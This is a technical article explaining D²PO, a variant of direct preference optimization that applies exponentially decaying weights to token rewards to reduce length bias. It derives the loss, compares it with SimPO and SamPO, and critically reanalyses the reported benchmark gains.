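# D²PO: direct preference optimization with token weights that decay by position

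## How DPO scores a response, and why length gets in the way

D²PO fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and gives the early part of each answer more weight than the late part. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Six of the eight authors work at the Chinese company Meituan and two at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The name is short for "temporal decay based DPO", where DPO is direct preference optimization, the older method that D²PO modifies. At least two unrelated methods share the name: the discriminator-guided DPO of *D2PO* (2024) and the "dual preference optimization" for planning by embodied agents in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (2025).

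### From a preference pair to a sum over tokens

DPO learns from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, and a person or another model has marked one of them as better. The better one is the chosen response, the other the rejected response. To learn from such verdicts, DPO relies on a statistical model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

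P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring one 88%.

Before DPO, the usual procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second stage has an exact solution. The best possible model π gives each response y the probability

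π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

So the language model's probabilities, set against the reference model's, already imply a reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

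loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, that is, by making the chosen response more probable than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO does not need to train a reward model or sample text along the way.

In the original objective, β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the reference model. In the loss, β multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios, so a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 when β is 0.1 and 200 when β is 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model. Shao and colleagues trained D²PO with β at 0.1.

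A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The score of a response therefore splits up:

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

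Each term on the right is a token reward. DPO gives every token reward a weight of 1, regardless of the token's position in the response. D²PO replaces that 1 with γ^t, which shrinks as the position t grows.

### Length bias

DPO sums token rewards, so a response's length can change its score regardless of its quality. Suppose that every token in both responses has a log-ratio of 0.01, meaning that the trained model makes each token about 1% more probable than the reference model does. With β at 0.1, each token reward is 0.001. A chosen response of 400 tokens then scores 0.4 and a rejected response of 200 tokens scores 0.2, a difference due only to length. If the log-ratios are −0.01 instead, the chosen response scores 0.2 lower than the rejected one.

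The size of each training step also depends on the margin. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one. It scales the whole step by σ(−margin), which gives more weight to pairs on which the model does badly. The multiplier is 0.55 at a margin of −0.2 and 0.45 at +0.2. Long responses also contribute more tokens to the step. As a result, according to *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO tends to push harder on long responses, up if they are chosen and down if they are rejected. By this reasoning, the outcome depends on the data. The case that matters in practice is the one *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes, where chosen responses are systematically longer and training encourages verbosity.

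Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this length effect in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two public sets of human comparisons, one of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit post summaries. They used three values of β (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05) and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The chosen responses in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, and smaller values of β led to longer answers.

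A gap of 5 to 8% in the data seems too small to explain a doubling, so Park and colleagues regressed the reward implied by the model's probabilities on answer length. Length explained 30 to 46% of the variance for answers that the trained models had written, but little or none for responses from the training data. The preference for length thus shows up mostly on text unlike the training pairs, where the model is extrapolating. It also shows up early in training. On the dialogue data, answers had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point.

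Park and colleagues then added a length penalty to the loss. Average lengths returned to near those of the starting model. Among runs with equal average length, the penalized models won more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Park and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only one model size and two fairly small datasets.

Newer evidence also shows that DPO lengthens answers, but suggests that the increase is well short of double. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 identified annotators, and trained each model with three random seeds. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by about a third, from 289 to 385 tokens, and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by about a fifth, from 310 to 378.

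Their comparison with formatting is more telling. The annotators favored Markdown formatting almost exactly as strongly as they favored length, yet DPO raised the rate of Markdown in the small model only from 58% to 62%, within the noise between seeds, and hardly at all in the larger one. If DPO only reproduced the annotators' preferences, Markdown use and length should have increased together. The difference is what one would expect if length affects the loss in a way that formatting does not, though the models' implied rewards did pick up some preference for Markdown, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

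*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, from 2024, also attributes the length problem to the loss. Its method, LD-DPO, reduces the influence of the tokens in the longer response that extend past the length of the shorter one. It cut output length by 10 to 40% while improving performance. Those extra tokens always come last, so LD-DPO is similar to D²PO, which also gives later tokens less weight.

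To explain the bias, Shao and colleagues plotted the loss of each of 1,000 random pairs against the difference in length between its two responses. Under DPO, pairs with a longer chosen response had large losses and pairs with a longer rejected response had small ones. They conclude that the pairs with large losses dominate training, so the model learns to prefer long answers. With the decay weight, the losses of the two groups are closer together.

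This pattern is the opposite of the example above with positive log-ratios, where a longer chosen response has a larger margin and so a smaller loss, but it matches the negative case. Most likely, the average token reward had fallen below zero by the time Shao and colleagues measured it. This would follow from a known tendency of DPO, which, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lowers the likelihood of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. The plot is decent evidence about which pairs receive the largest updates, but it does not measure how long the resulting answers are.

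### On-policy and off-policy data

The source of the training responses matters for this. Off-policy pairs contain responses from other models, while on-policy pairs contain responses sampled from the model about to be trained or, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines them, from a recent checkpoint of it. Researchers often generate on-policy responses in one batch before training starts, which takes less work than sampling and judging new ones throughout. In reinforcement learning, the term "on-policy" has a stricter meaning and refers to samples from the current model.

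Shao and colleagues trained on both off-policy and on-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs are the original ones in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses. For the on-policy pairs, each starting model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

The choice between on-policy and off-policy data affects quality as well as length, and which is better depends on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy DPO scored 5.7 points higher than off-policy DPO in math and 7.0 higher in coding, but about 3 points lower in both creative writing and personal recommendations.

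In the D²PO experiments, plain DPO on off-policy data made answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts 1 to 5% shorter than the starting model's, for all three main models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B). On-policy, with β at 0.1, answers were 11% longer for Gemma and Mistral and unchanged for Llama. Shao and colleagues attribute the on-policy verbosity to the reward model, which tends to score long responses higher, so the preference pairs favor longer responses. That is plausible, but the length bias that motivates D²PO still looks modest in their on-policy experiments and absent in the off-policy ones. One possible reason is that the starting models were finished chat models, which may already have been through preference training.

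### The benchmarks and their standing

Shao and colleagues tested their models mainly on three benchmarks that use a strong language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn prompts from five older datasets, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The version of Arena-Hard they used has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It is also scored by win rate against a baseline. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, with follow-up turns, and the judge grades each answer out of ten.

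Judge models favor long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their responses. A training method that makes a model wordier can therefore raise its win rate without making it more useful. The length-controlled win rate, which AlpacaEval's developers introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent this. It is computed by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, then removing the length term. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) says this adjustment makes scores harder to inflate through verbosity and brings them closer to the human rankings on Chatbot Arena. Its survey of earlier work also mentions the argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the adjustment also removes credit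 for some real quality. AlpacaEval 2 results usually include both the raw and length-controlled win rates, while the main Arena-Hard results for D²PO are not adjusted for length.

In 2026 researchers still use all three benchmarks, but with more doubts than in 2024. Tatsu Lab warns on its *alpaca eval* page that the prompts may not represent advanced uses and that judges may favor style over accuracy. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard dates from December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the vendor Klu. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard judges are closed models, which companies update silently and eventually retire, so old scores become outdated and impossible to reproduce. They also compared judges' rankings of 20 strong models with human votes. With newer judge models, the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard set-ups reached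 rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.75, with very wide error bars. The benchmarks' developers had found higher correlations on models that differed more in quality.

Statistical power matters more for D²PO, because its case rests on differences between similar models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many prompts it takes to tell two models apart when each is compared only with a common baseline. If the better model wins on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, the test needs roughly 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, more than AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard contains. At 60%, it needs 250 to 340, which both benchmarks have.

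The judge also adds noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran the same judge three times on the same 500 pairs of answers from a later version of Arena-Hard, with its sampling temperature at zero. The totals were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21% of the individual verdicts changed between two runs, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the total. A one-point lead on such a benchmark can come from the judge alone.

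## How the decay weight works

D²PO keeps the DPO loss and changes only the weight on each token reward. Write uₜ(y) for the token reward at position t in response y, now counting the first token as position 0. The D²PO loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ( Σₜ γ^t uₜ(chosen) − Σₜ γ^t uₜ(rejected) )

where each sum runs to the end of its own response. The decay factor γ is a little below 1; Shao and colleagues tried 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. At γ = 1 every weight is 1 and the loss is DPO's again. In the *D2PO* code repository that they released, setting gamma below 1 is all it takes to turn a DPO run into a D²PO run.

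The weight halves about every 34 tokens at γ = 0.98, every 14 at 0.95 and every 69 at 0.99. At 0.98, it is 0.13 at position 100, 0.018 at position 200 and 0.0003 at position 400, so the first 114 tokens of a long response account for 90% of its total weight. The weight also scales each token's contribution to the gradient, so at 0.98 the token at position 200 contributes less than a fiftieth as much as the first, other things being equal.

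### The weights next to those of SimPO and SamPO

Two earlier methods also change the weights to deal with length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by the average log-probability of its tokens under the trained model alone:

loss = −log σ( (β / |chosen|) log π(chosen | x) − (β / |rejected|) log π(rejected | x) − m )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and m is the target margin, the fixed amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The average removes the effect of length and is close to what a model maximizes when it generates text. DPO's reward is not close to that quantity. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

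SamPO keeps the reference model and evens out the number of tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, take n, the length of the shorter response, and draw n tokens uniformly at random from each of the two:

loss = −log σ( Σ uₜ(chosen) over n sampled tokens − Σ uₜ(rejected) over n sampled tokens )

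SamPO keeps all the tokens of the shorter response and samples tokens from the whole length of the longer one. Shao and colleagues describe it as limiting the reward to the range of the shorter response, which could be read as cutting off the end of the longer one. Lu and colleagues also considered dividing each sum by its length and rescaling by the average length of the pair, but they preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens.

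Take the earlier example of a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 200, with γ at 0.98:

| Method | Weight on a token | What it multiplies | Total weight, 400 tokens | Total weight, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | log-ratio to the reference model | 400 | 200 |
| SamPO | 1 if sampled, otherwise 0 | log-ratio to the reference model | 200 | 200 |
| SimPO | 1 / response length | log-probability | 1 | 1 |
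| D²PO | γ^t | log-ratio to the reference model | 50.0 | 49.1 |

If every token reward is 0.001, a 400-token chosen response gets an advantage of 0.2 over a 200-token rejected response under DPO, for its length alone. Under D²PO with γ = 0.98, the two scores are about 0.0500 and 0.0491, so the advantage falls to about 0.0009. It falls because the weights form a geometric series, whose sum stays below 1 / (1 − γ), or 50 here, however long the response is. By position 200, the sum has nearly reached that limit.

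The correction is weaker for short answers. When a 40-token answer is compared with a 20-token one, the weights sum to 27.7 and 16.6, so the longer answer's advantage falls only from 0.02 to 0.011. SimPO and SamPO would remove the advantage at any length if token rewards (or, for SimPO, log-probabilities) were uniform.

The decay also reduces the total weight on a response, which affects comparisons between D²PO and DPO. For a 400-token response, the total drops from 400 to 50, so with uniform log-ratios the model has to move eight times as far from the reference model on each token to reach the same margin. This resembles training DPO with a smaller β, so a D²PO run and a DPO run that both use β = 0.1 do not constrain the model equally.

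Some other decaying weights don't limit the total in this way. Shao and colleagues also tried a "head" scheme, which gives full weight to the first γT tokens of a response of length T and none to the rest, and a linear scheme, in which the weight falls to zero at token γT. In both, doubling the length of the response doubles the total weight. A power law, 1 / t^γ, comes closer to the exponential, since for γ near 1 its total grows roughly as the logarithm of the length.

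### Deriving the loss

The derivation extends one by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, who treat writing as a series of decisions. The state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action aₜ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Each action earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The value V*(s) is the most that a model can expect to collect from state s onward, after paying the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Q*(s, a) is the corresponding figure once the model has picked token a. Shao and colleagues add a discount factor γ to the equation that links the two:

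Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) + γ V*(sₜ₊₁)

The value after the last token is zero because no reward remains. Rafailov and colleagues omit γ from this equation and note that work on human feedback typically does the same.

A standard result for this kind of problem says that the best policy π* (the model's rule for picking tokens) satisfies

β log π*(aₜ | sₜ) = Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)

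Solving the first equation for the reward and using the second to replace Q* gives

r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log [π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] + V*(sₜ) − γ V*(sₜ₊₁)

Now multiply by γ^t. The value terms become γ^t V*(sₜ) − γ^(t+1) V*(sₜ₊₁), and in the sum over the whole response the second part for each token cancels the first part for the next. Only the value at the start survives:

Σₜ γ^t r(sₜ, aₜ) = V*(s₀) + Σₜ γ^t β log [π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

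Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(s₀) is equal for both and cancels in the difference, just as Z(x) does in DPO. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and replacing π* with the model in training gives the D²PO loss. In the paper, the sum in this last equation starts at t = 1, which leaves out the first token. The final loss correctly starts at t = 0, so the error is harmless.

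Using Bradley-Terry is the step that needs an assumption. The chance of preferring one response must depend on the difference in discounted reward, which means that whoever judges the pair cares less about a reward the later it comes. Shao and colleagues justify this by noting that a model's predictions grow more certain as the context gets longer, and infer that the first tokens contribute more to the total. But an observation about the model is little evidence of how a judge weighs the parts of an answer.

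The same loss also follows from assuming that preferences depend on an undiscounted sum of rewards. The state includes every token so far, so a reward can depend on position, and we can define a new reward r′ₜ = γ^t rₜ. Preferences then follow the plain sum of r′, and the discount moves to the drift penalty, which becomes βγ^t for the token at position t. Under this assumption, judges care about all parts of the response equally, and training allows the model to drift more in the later parts.

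*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind to derive a loss with arbitrary token weights. Its weights sum to the response length, as DPO's do, and its solution is only near-optimal, whereas the value terms in D²PO cancel exactly. The penalty holds the model closest to the reference on the tokens that count most, which Huang, Li and colleagues concede may seem counterintuitive. They argue that these tokens dominate the implied reward, so a model can exploit the reward's flaws most easily there.

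### Earlier losses with the same weight

Shao and colleagues took the idea from image generation. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, put γ^t into a DPO-style loss for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The first steps set the outline and the later ones fill in detail. Yang and colleagues argue that people judging a picture first check its shapes and its match with the prompt, and look at finer details only if those are right. They explicitly assume that the quality of a generation is its discounted sum of rewards.

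Yang and colleagues compare two chains of steps that always have equal length, so length bias plays no part. Their derivation also needs a lower bound that D²PO's does not. They relate each step's reward to the policy without a term for future value, which leaves a separate normalizing constant at every step, and these constants do not cancel between the two chains. They show that, for a suitably adjusted reward and a strong enough penalty, the constants raise the preference probability. Dropping the constants therefore gives a lower bound on that probability, and they train on this bound.

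A closer match from robotics is the loss in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which compares discounted sums of log-probabilities, Σₜ γ^t α log π(aₜ | sₜ), where α corresponds to β. This is the reference-free form of D²PO, published more than a year earlier, and Shao and colleagues do not cite it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates a version with a reference model, which uses the same log-ratio as D²PO's main loss.

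Hejna and colleagues started from a different theory of preference. They assume that people judge behavior by its regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available, and they discount that regret over time. Using regret instead of reward matters for robots, because people often compare short clips that begin or end in different situations. It doesn't change the loss for two complete answers to the same prompt, because discounted reward and negative discounted regret differ only by V*(s₀), which cancels. D²PO's contribution is therefore mostly the application to language models and the argument about length.

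### Counting from the prompt

By default, Shao and colleagues start the decay at the first token of the prompt rather than the first token of the response. If the prompt has l tokens, the first response token gets the weight γ^l, the next one γ^(l+1), and so on. This multiplies both sums in the loss by γ^l, which is the same as replacing β with βγ^l.

With γ at 0.98 and β at 0.1, a 100-token prompt gives an effective β of 0.013, and a 300-token prompt gives 0.0002. The relative weights within a response stay the same, so this doesn't reduce length bias any further, but it does change how much each pair counts. At the start of training, all margins are zero and the gradient is proportional to the effective β, so a pair with a 300-token prompt has a gradient about 57 times smaller than a similar pair with a 100-token prompt. Pairs with long prompts, such as those that include a document to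 summarize, therefore contribute little to training.

The derivation treats the prompt as the starting state and counts from the first token the model writes, so it gives no reason to count from the start of the prompt. Shao and colleagues justify that choice by its results. Counting from the prompt scored higher than counting from the response on all three main models, and they conclude that proper scaling is very important. However, they ran D²PO only with β at 0.1 and did not test counting from the response with a smaller fixed β. That test would show whether the gain comes from the lower β in general or from the way it varies with the prompt.

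### Does theory favor a γ below 1?

Shao and colleagues also offer a theorem on the choice of γ. It concerns suboptimality, the gap in expected total reward between the best policy and the trained one, with both totals undiscounted. Let H be the maximum number of tokens, R the largest possible size of a single reward, and S = (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ) the sum of the decay weights over H tokens. Let ε be the average mismatch between the two policies, measured as the total variation distance between their next-token probabilities. (It is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they never overlap.) The theorem states that

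suboptimality ≤ 2(H − S)R + 2S²εR

The proof splits the gap between the best policy and the trained policy into three parts. Two come from switching between undiscounted and discounted totals, once for each policy. Each switch changes the total by at most (H − S)R, and together they give the first term of the bound. The third part is the gap between the two policies under discounted totals, which the second term bounds.

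As γ rises, S rises, so the first term shrinks and the second grows. The sum of a falling and a rising term can have its minimum at either end of the range, so it does not follow, as Shao and colleagues infer, that some γ strictly between 0 and 1 must give the lowest bound. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero puts the minimum at S = 1 / (2ε), but S can only lie between 1 and H. For H = 400 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is at S = 50, which means a γ near 0.98, in line with the value that Shao and colleagues favor. For ε = 0.001, the minimum would be at S = 500, which is above H, so the best choice is γ = 1, or plain DPO. Plain DPO is best whenever ε is at most 1 / (2H), which is 0.00125 here.

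Even where the bound favors 0.98, it barely restricts the gap. Each of the 400 rewards lies between −R and R, so no gap can exceed 800R, and the bound at S = 50 only lowers that limit to 750R.

For a given trained policy, the left side of the inequality does not contain the decay factor γ, so changing γ on the right makes the bound tighter or looser without changing how good the policy is. The decay factor can affect the outcome only by changing which policy training produces, and therefore ε, but the theorem treats ε as fixed. The proof does not use the D²PO loss or the preference data either, so the case for a γ below 1 has to rest on experiments.

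### Dropping the reference model

D²PO also has a reference-free version, which replaces each log-ratio with the trained model's log-probability:

loss = −log σ( Σₜ γ^t β log π(chosenₜ | …) − Σₜ γ^t β log π(rejectedₜ | …) )

The dots stand for the prompt and the earlier tokens of the same response. Not using a second model saves memory and computation.

Shao and colleagues argue that the reference model is dispensable, based on its role in DPO. Because the reference model is frozen, it contributes a constant to the loss for each pair, β log [π_ref(rejected | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)]. This term acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. The more the reference model favors the chosen response, the further ahead of the rejected response the trained model has to put it. If the reference model finds both responses about equally likely, the term is near zero and leaving it out changes little.

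The D²PO paper measured this margin on UltraFeedback. It averaged closer to zero and varied less for on-policy pairs than for off-policy pairs, as expected when both responses come from the reference model. The paper therefore uses the reference-free loss only on on-policy data. This argument is reasonable but loose, because individual pairs can still have large positive or negative margins when the average is near zero. The off-policy runs do support the restriction, since reference-free methods were unstable in them and SimPO broke down completely on one of the models.

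The decay weight matters more here than in the main loss. Log-probabilities are negative, so a plain sum falls with every extra token. Meng and colleagues point out that when the chosen response is the longer one, training has to inflate the probabilities of long text to put it ahead. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.2 (a probability of about 82%) and β is 0.1. Without decay, a 400-token response scores −8 and a 200-token response scores −4. With γ at 0.98 and positions counted from the start of the response, they score −1.00 and −0.98. D²PO therefore doesn't need SimPO's division by length.

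The two reference-free losses still weight tokens differently. SimPO weights all the tokens in a response equally, but each token counts for more in a short response than in a long one. D²PO gives tokens at the same position the same weight in both responses, and early tokens count for more. Multiplying β by the sum of the token weights gives totals of similar size for the two losses. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, and its weights add up to 1, so the total equals β. D²PO uses a β of 0.1, and its weights add up to about 50, so the total is about 5 before any reduction for the prompt.

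SimPO also has a target margin, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, while D²PO has none. *ξ-DPO* (2026), citing earlier work, describes the target margin as an implicit representation of the reference model. Under this interpretation, DPO sets a separate margin for each pair, SimPO uses one constant for all pairs, and reference-free D²PO sets the margin to zero.

Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the trained model near its starting point. Hejna and colleagues warn that, with a finite dataset, many policies can reach the same minimum of this kind of loss, including some that put high probability on actions absent from the data. They suggest adding a regularizer. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO stay close to the starting model without one, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large language models. D²PO's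 reference-free version relies on similar conditions, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and responses written by the starting model.

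## What the benchmarks showed, and what explains the gains

Shao and colleagues ran their main experiments on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B, using prompts from UltraFeedback. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' answers.

The table gives results for on-policy training, which uses each model's own responses. Each cell gives the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent. All D²PO rows use β = 0.1 and γ = 0.98.

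| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral-NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.1 / 27.6 | 47.2 / 44.1 | 47.7 / 46.5 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.6 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 56.7 | 53.3 / 59.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 49.9 / 45.2 | 57.1 / 65.2 | 57.3 / 63.6 |
| D²PO, decay from the prompt | 53.5 / 47.3 | 59.7 / 66.4 | 62.1 / 62.3 |
| D²PO, decay from the answer | 52.3 / 42.8 | 55.3 / 64.2 | 59.3 / 60.5 |
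| SimPO | 50.3 / 41.9 | 58.4 / 65.0 | 55.0 / 61.9 |
| D²PO, reference-free | 53.9 / 46.1 | 60.8 / 65.7 | 62.4 / 63.6 |

D²PO in its default form beats DPO at β = 0.1 by 5.9, 6.3 and 8.8 points in LC win rate and by 4.9, 9.7 and 3.3 points in Arena-Hard win rate, which are the gains reported in the paper's abstract. With an older GPT-4 judge, the LC gains are similar, at 7.2, 9.2 and 8.0 points. On MT-Bench, the two methods score within 0.2 points of each other.

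In the off-policy setting, D²PO beat DPO by 2.8, 2.2 and 5.2 points on LC win rate and by 9.3, 7.7 and 3.3 points on Arena-Hard. The main results use a γ chosen for each model, 0.97 for Llama and Mistral and 0.98 for Gemma. DPO had no such tuning, since the off-policy results include it only at β = 0.1. On Llama, IPO, a variant of DPO that drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, had the best LC win rate, with 45.7 against D²PO's 43.0.

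### DPO with a smaller β

The appendix adds on-policy DPO runs at β = 0.01, which Shao and colleagues found to work better than 0.1. Against these runs, D²PO's lead in LC win rate shrinks to 3.6, 2.7 and 4.8 points (calculated from unrounded scores). The differences on Arena-Hard are +2.1, +1.2 and −1.3, which are hard to tell from zero because the judge alone can shift the total by a point. The differences in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 are also mixed, at −0.9, +2.7 and −1.4. So, apart from the gain in LC win rate, plain DPO with a smaller β achieves most of the improvement reported in the abstract.

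The choice of γ also inflates D²PO's results a little. Shao and colleagues tried four values and favored 0.98, which had the highest on-policy LC and Arena-Hard scores on all three models, but they chose it using the same benchmarks they report. Across the three models, the other values (0.95, 0.97 and 0.99) give nine more runs. Compared with DPO at β = 0.01, all nine have a higher LC win rate, by 1.5 points on average, but eight have a lower Arena-Hard win rate. The LC advantage therefore looks real but smaller than in the best runs, and there is little sign of an advantage on Arena-Hard.

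A smaller β closes much of the gap because D²PO's decay has a similar effect to lowering β. With γ at 0.98 and decay from the start of the answer, the total weight on a 400-token response is an eighth of DPO's, so D²PO at β = 0.1 is about equal to DPO at β = 0.0125. The DPO runs at 0.01 are therefore a much closer match for D²PO than the runs at 0.1, although the match is rough because log-ratios vary along a response. *Se-DPO* (2026) also treats token weighting as a matter of β, giving each position its own value.

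The closest comparison in the table is between DPO at β = 0.01 and D²PO with decay from the answer. They have similar total weights and differ mainly in that D²PO puts most of its weight on the early tokens. D²PO's LC win rate is 2.4 points higher on Llama and 2.0 higher on Mistral, but 1.7 lower on Gemma. Its Arena-Hard scores are lower on all three models, by 2.4, 1.0 and 3.1 points. If early tokens were the main source of the gains, this version of D²PO should have done better.

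Starting the decay at the prompt lowers the effective β further, to around 0.002 for a 100-token prompt, and no DPO run used a comparable value. Shao and colleagues tried only two values of β for DPO, and the smaller one did better, so the best value may be smaller still. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained their attention-weighted version of DPO at β = 0.005. β was not properly tuned for D²PO either, since every run used 0.1 and only γ varied. A fair test would try several values of β for both methods.

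A smaller β does not always help. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on math, reasoning, coding and question answering. As β fell, standard DPO got sharply worse, while their version, which weakens the penalty on some tokens of the rejected response, kept improving. Token weights may therefore make a small β safer. D²PO could have a similar benefit, and DPO might do badly at β = 0.002 where D²PO does well, but nobody has published that comparison.

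### Other weightings

Shao and colleagues compared four decay shapes on Gemma, and the results fit the explanation based on β. The table below adds the two DPO runs and, in the second column, β times the total weight on a 400-token response. This column assumes that γ was 0.98 throughout and that positions count from the start of the answer. (Counting from the prompt would lower the exponential and power-law figures further.)

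| Weighting | β × total weight | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | Answer length against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (DPO, β = 0.1) | 40 | 53.4 | 56.7 | +11% |
| Head (full weight, then none) | 39 | 54.7 | 57.4 | +13% |
| Linear | 20 | 54.5 | 59.4 | +9% |
| Exponential (D²PO) | 5 | 59.7 | 66.4 | +25% |
| Uniform (DPO, β = 0.01) | 4 | 57.1 | 65.2 | +24% |
| Power law | 0.7 | 57.7 | 71.2 | +28% |

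Linear decay favors early tokens all the way through a response, yet it beats DPO at β = 0.1 by only 1.1 points on LC win rate and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. The large gains come from the three runs with a low total weight, one of which is plain DPO with no decay. Those three runs also produced the longest answers. These results don't rule out some effect of position, because they cover only one model and six runs, and the exponential decay is both steeper than the linear decay and smaller in total weight.

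The power law had the highest Arena-Hard score, 4.8 points above D²PO and 6.0 above DPO at β = 0.01. Shao and colleagues still prefer the exponential because it controls length better. The power law's Arena-Hard answers were 14% longer than D²PO's, and the main Arena-Hard score does not adjust for length, so some of the lead may come from length.

Shao and colleagues also tried γ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight than earlier ones. At γ = 1.01 the on-policy Arena-Hard scores were 28.1, 43.7 and 44.2, about the same as the starting models', and at 1.02 training collapsed on Gemma and Mistral. They take this as proof that early tokens are crucial. But at γ = 1.01 the weights on a 400-token response add up to about 5,250, or 13 times DPO's total, and counting positions from the prompt makes the total larger still. That is like training DPO with β well above 1, which would keep any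 model close to where it started. The experiment changes both the order of the weights and their sum, so it cannot show which caused the poor results.

Rescaling the weights would separate these effects. When Huang and colleagues tested a variant of their method whose weights sum to 1 instead of the response length, they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. Shao and colleagues could have tested directly whether early tokens matter more by running D²PO with its weights in reverse order, which would keep their total the same.

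The off-policy runs show a similar pattern as γ varies. All three models had their best Arena-Hard score at γ = 0.95, the strongest decay. Llama's score fell from 40.0 at 0.95 to 37.0, 35.1 and 30.4 as γ rose to 0.99, while DPO scored 27.7. Mistral scored slightly below DPO at 0.98 and 0.99. Again, a smaller γ both shifts weight toward the start and reduces the total weight.

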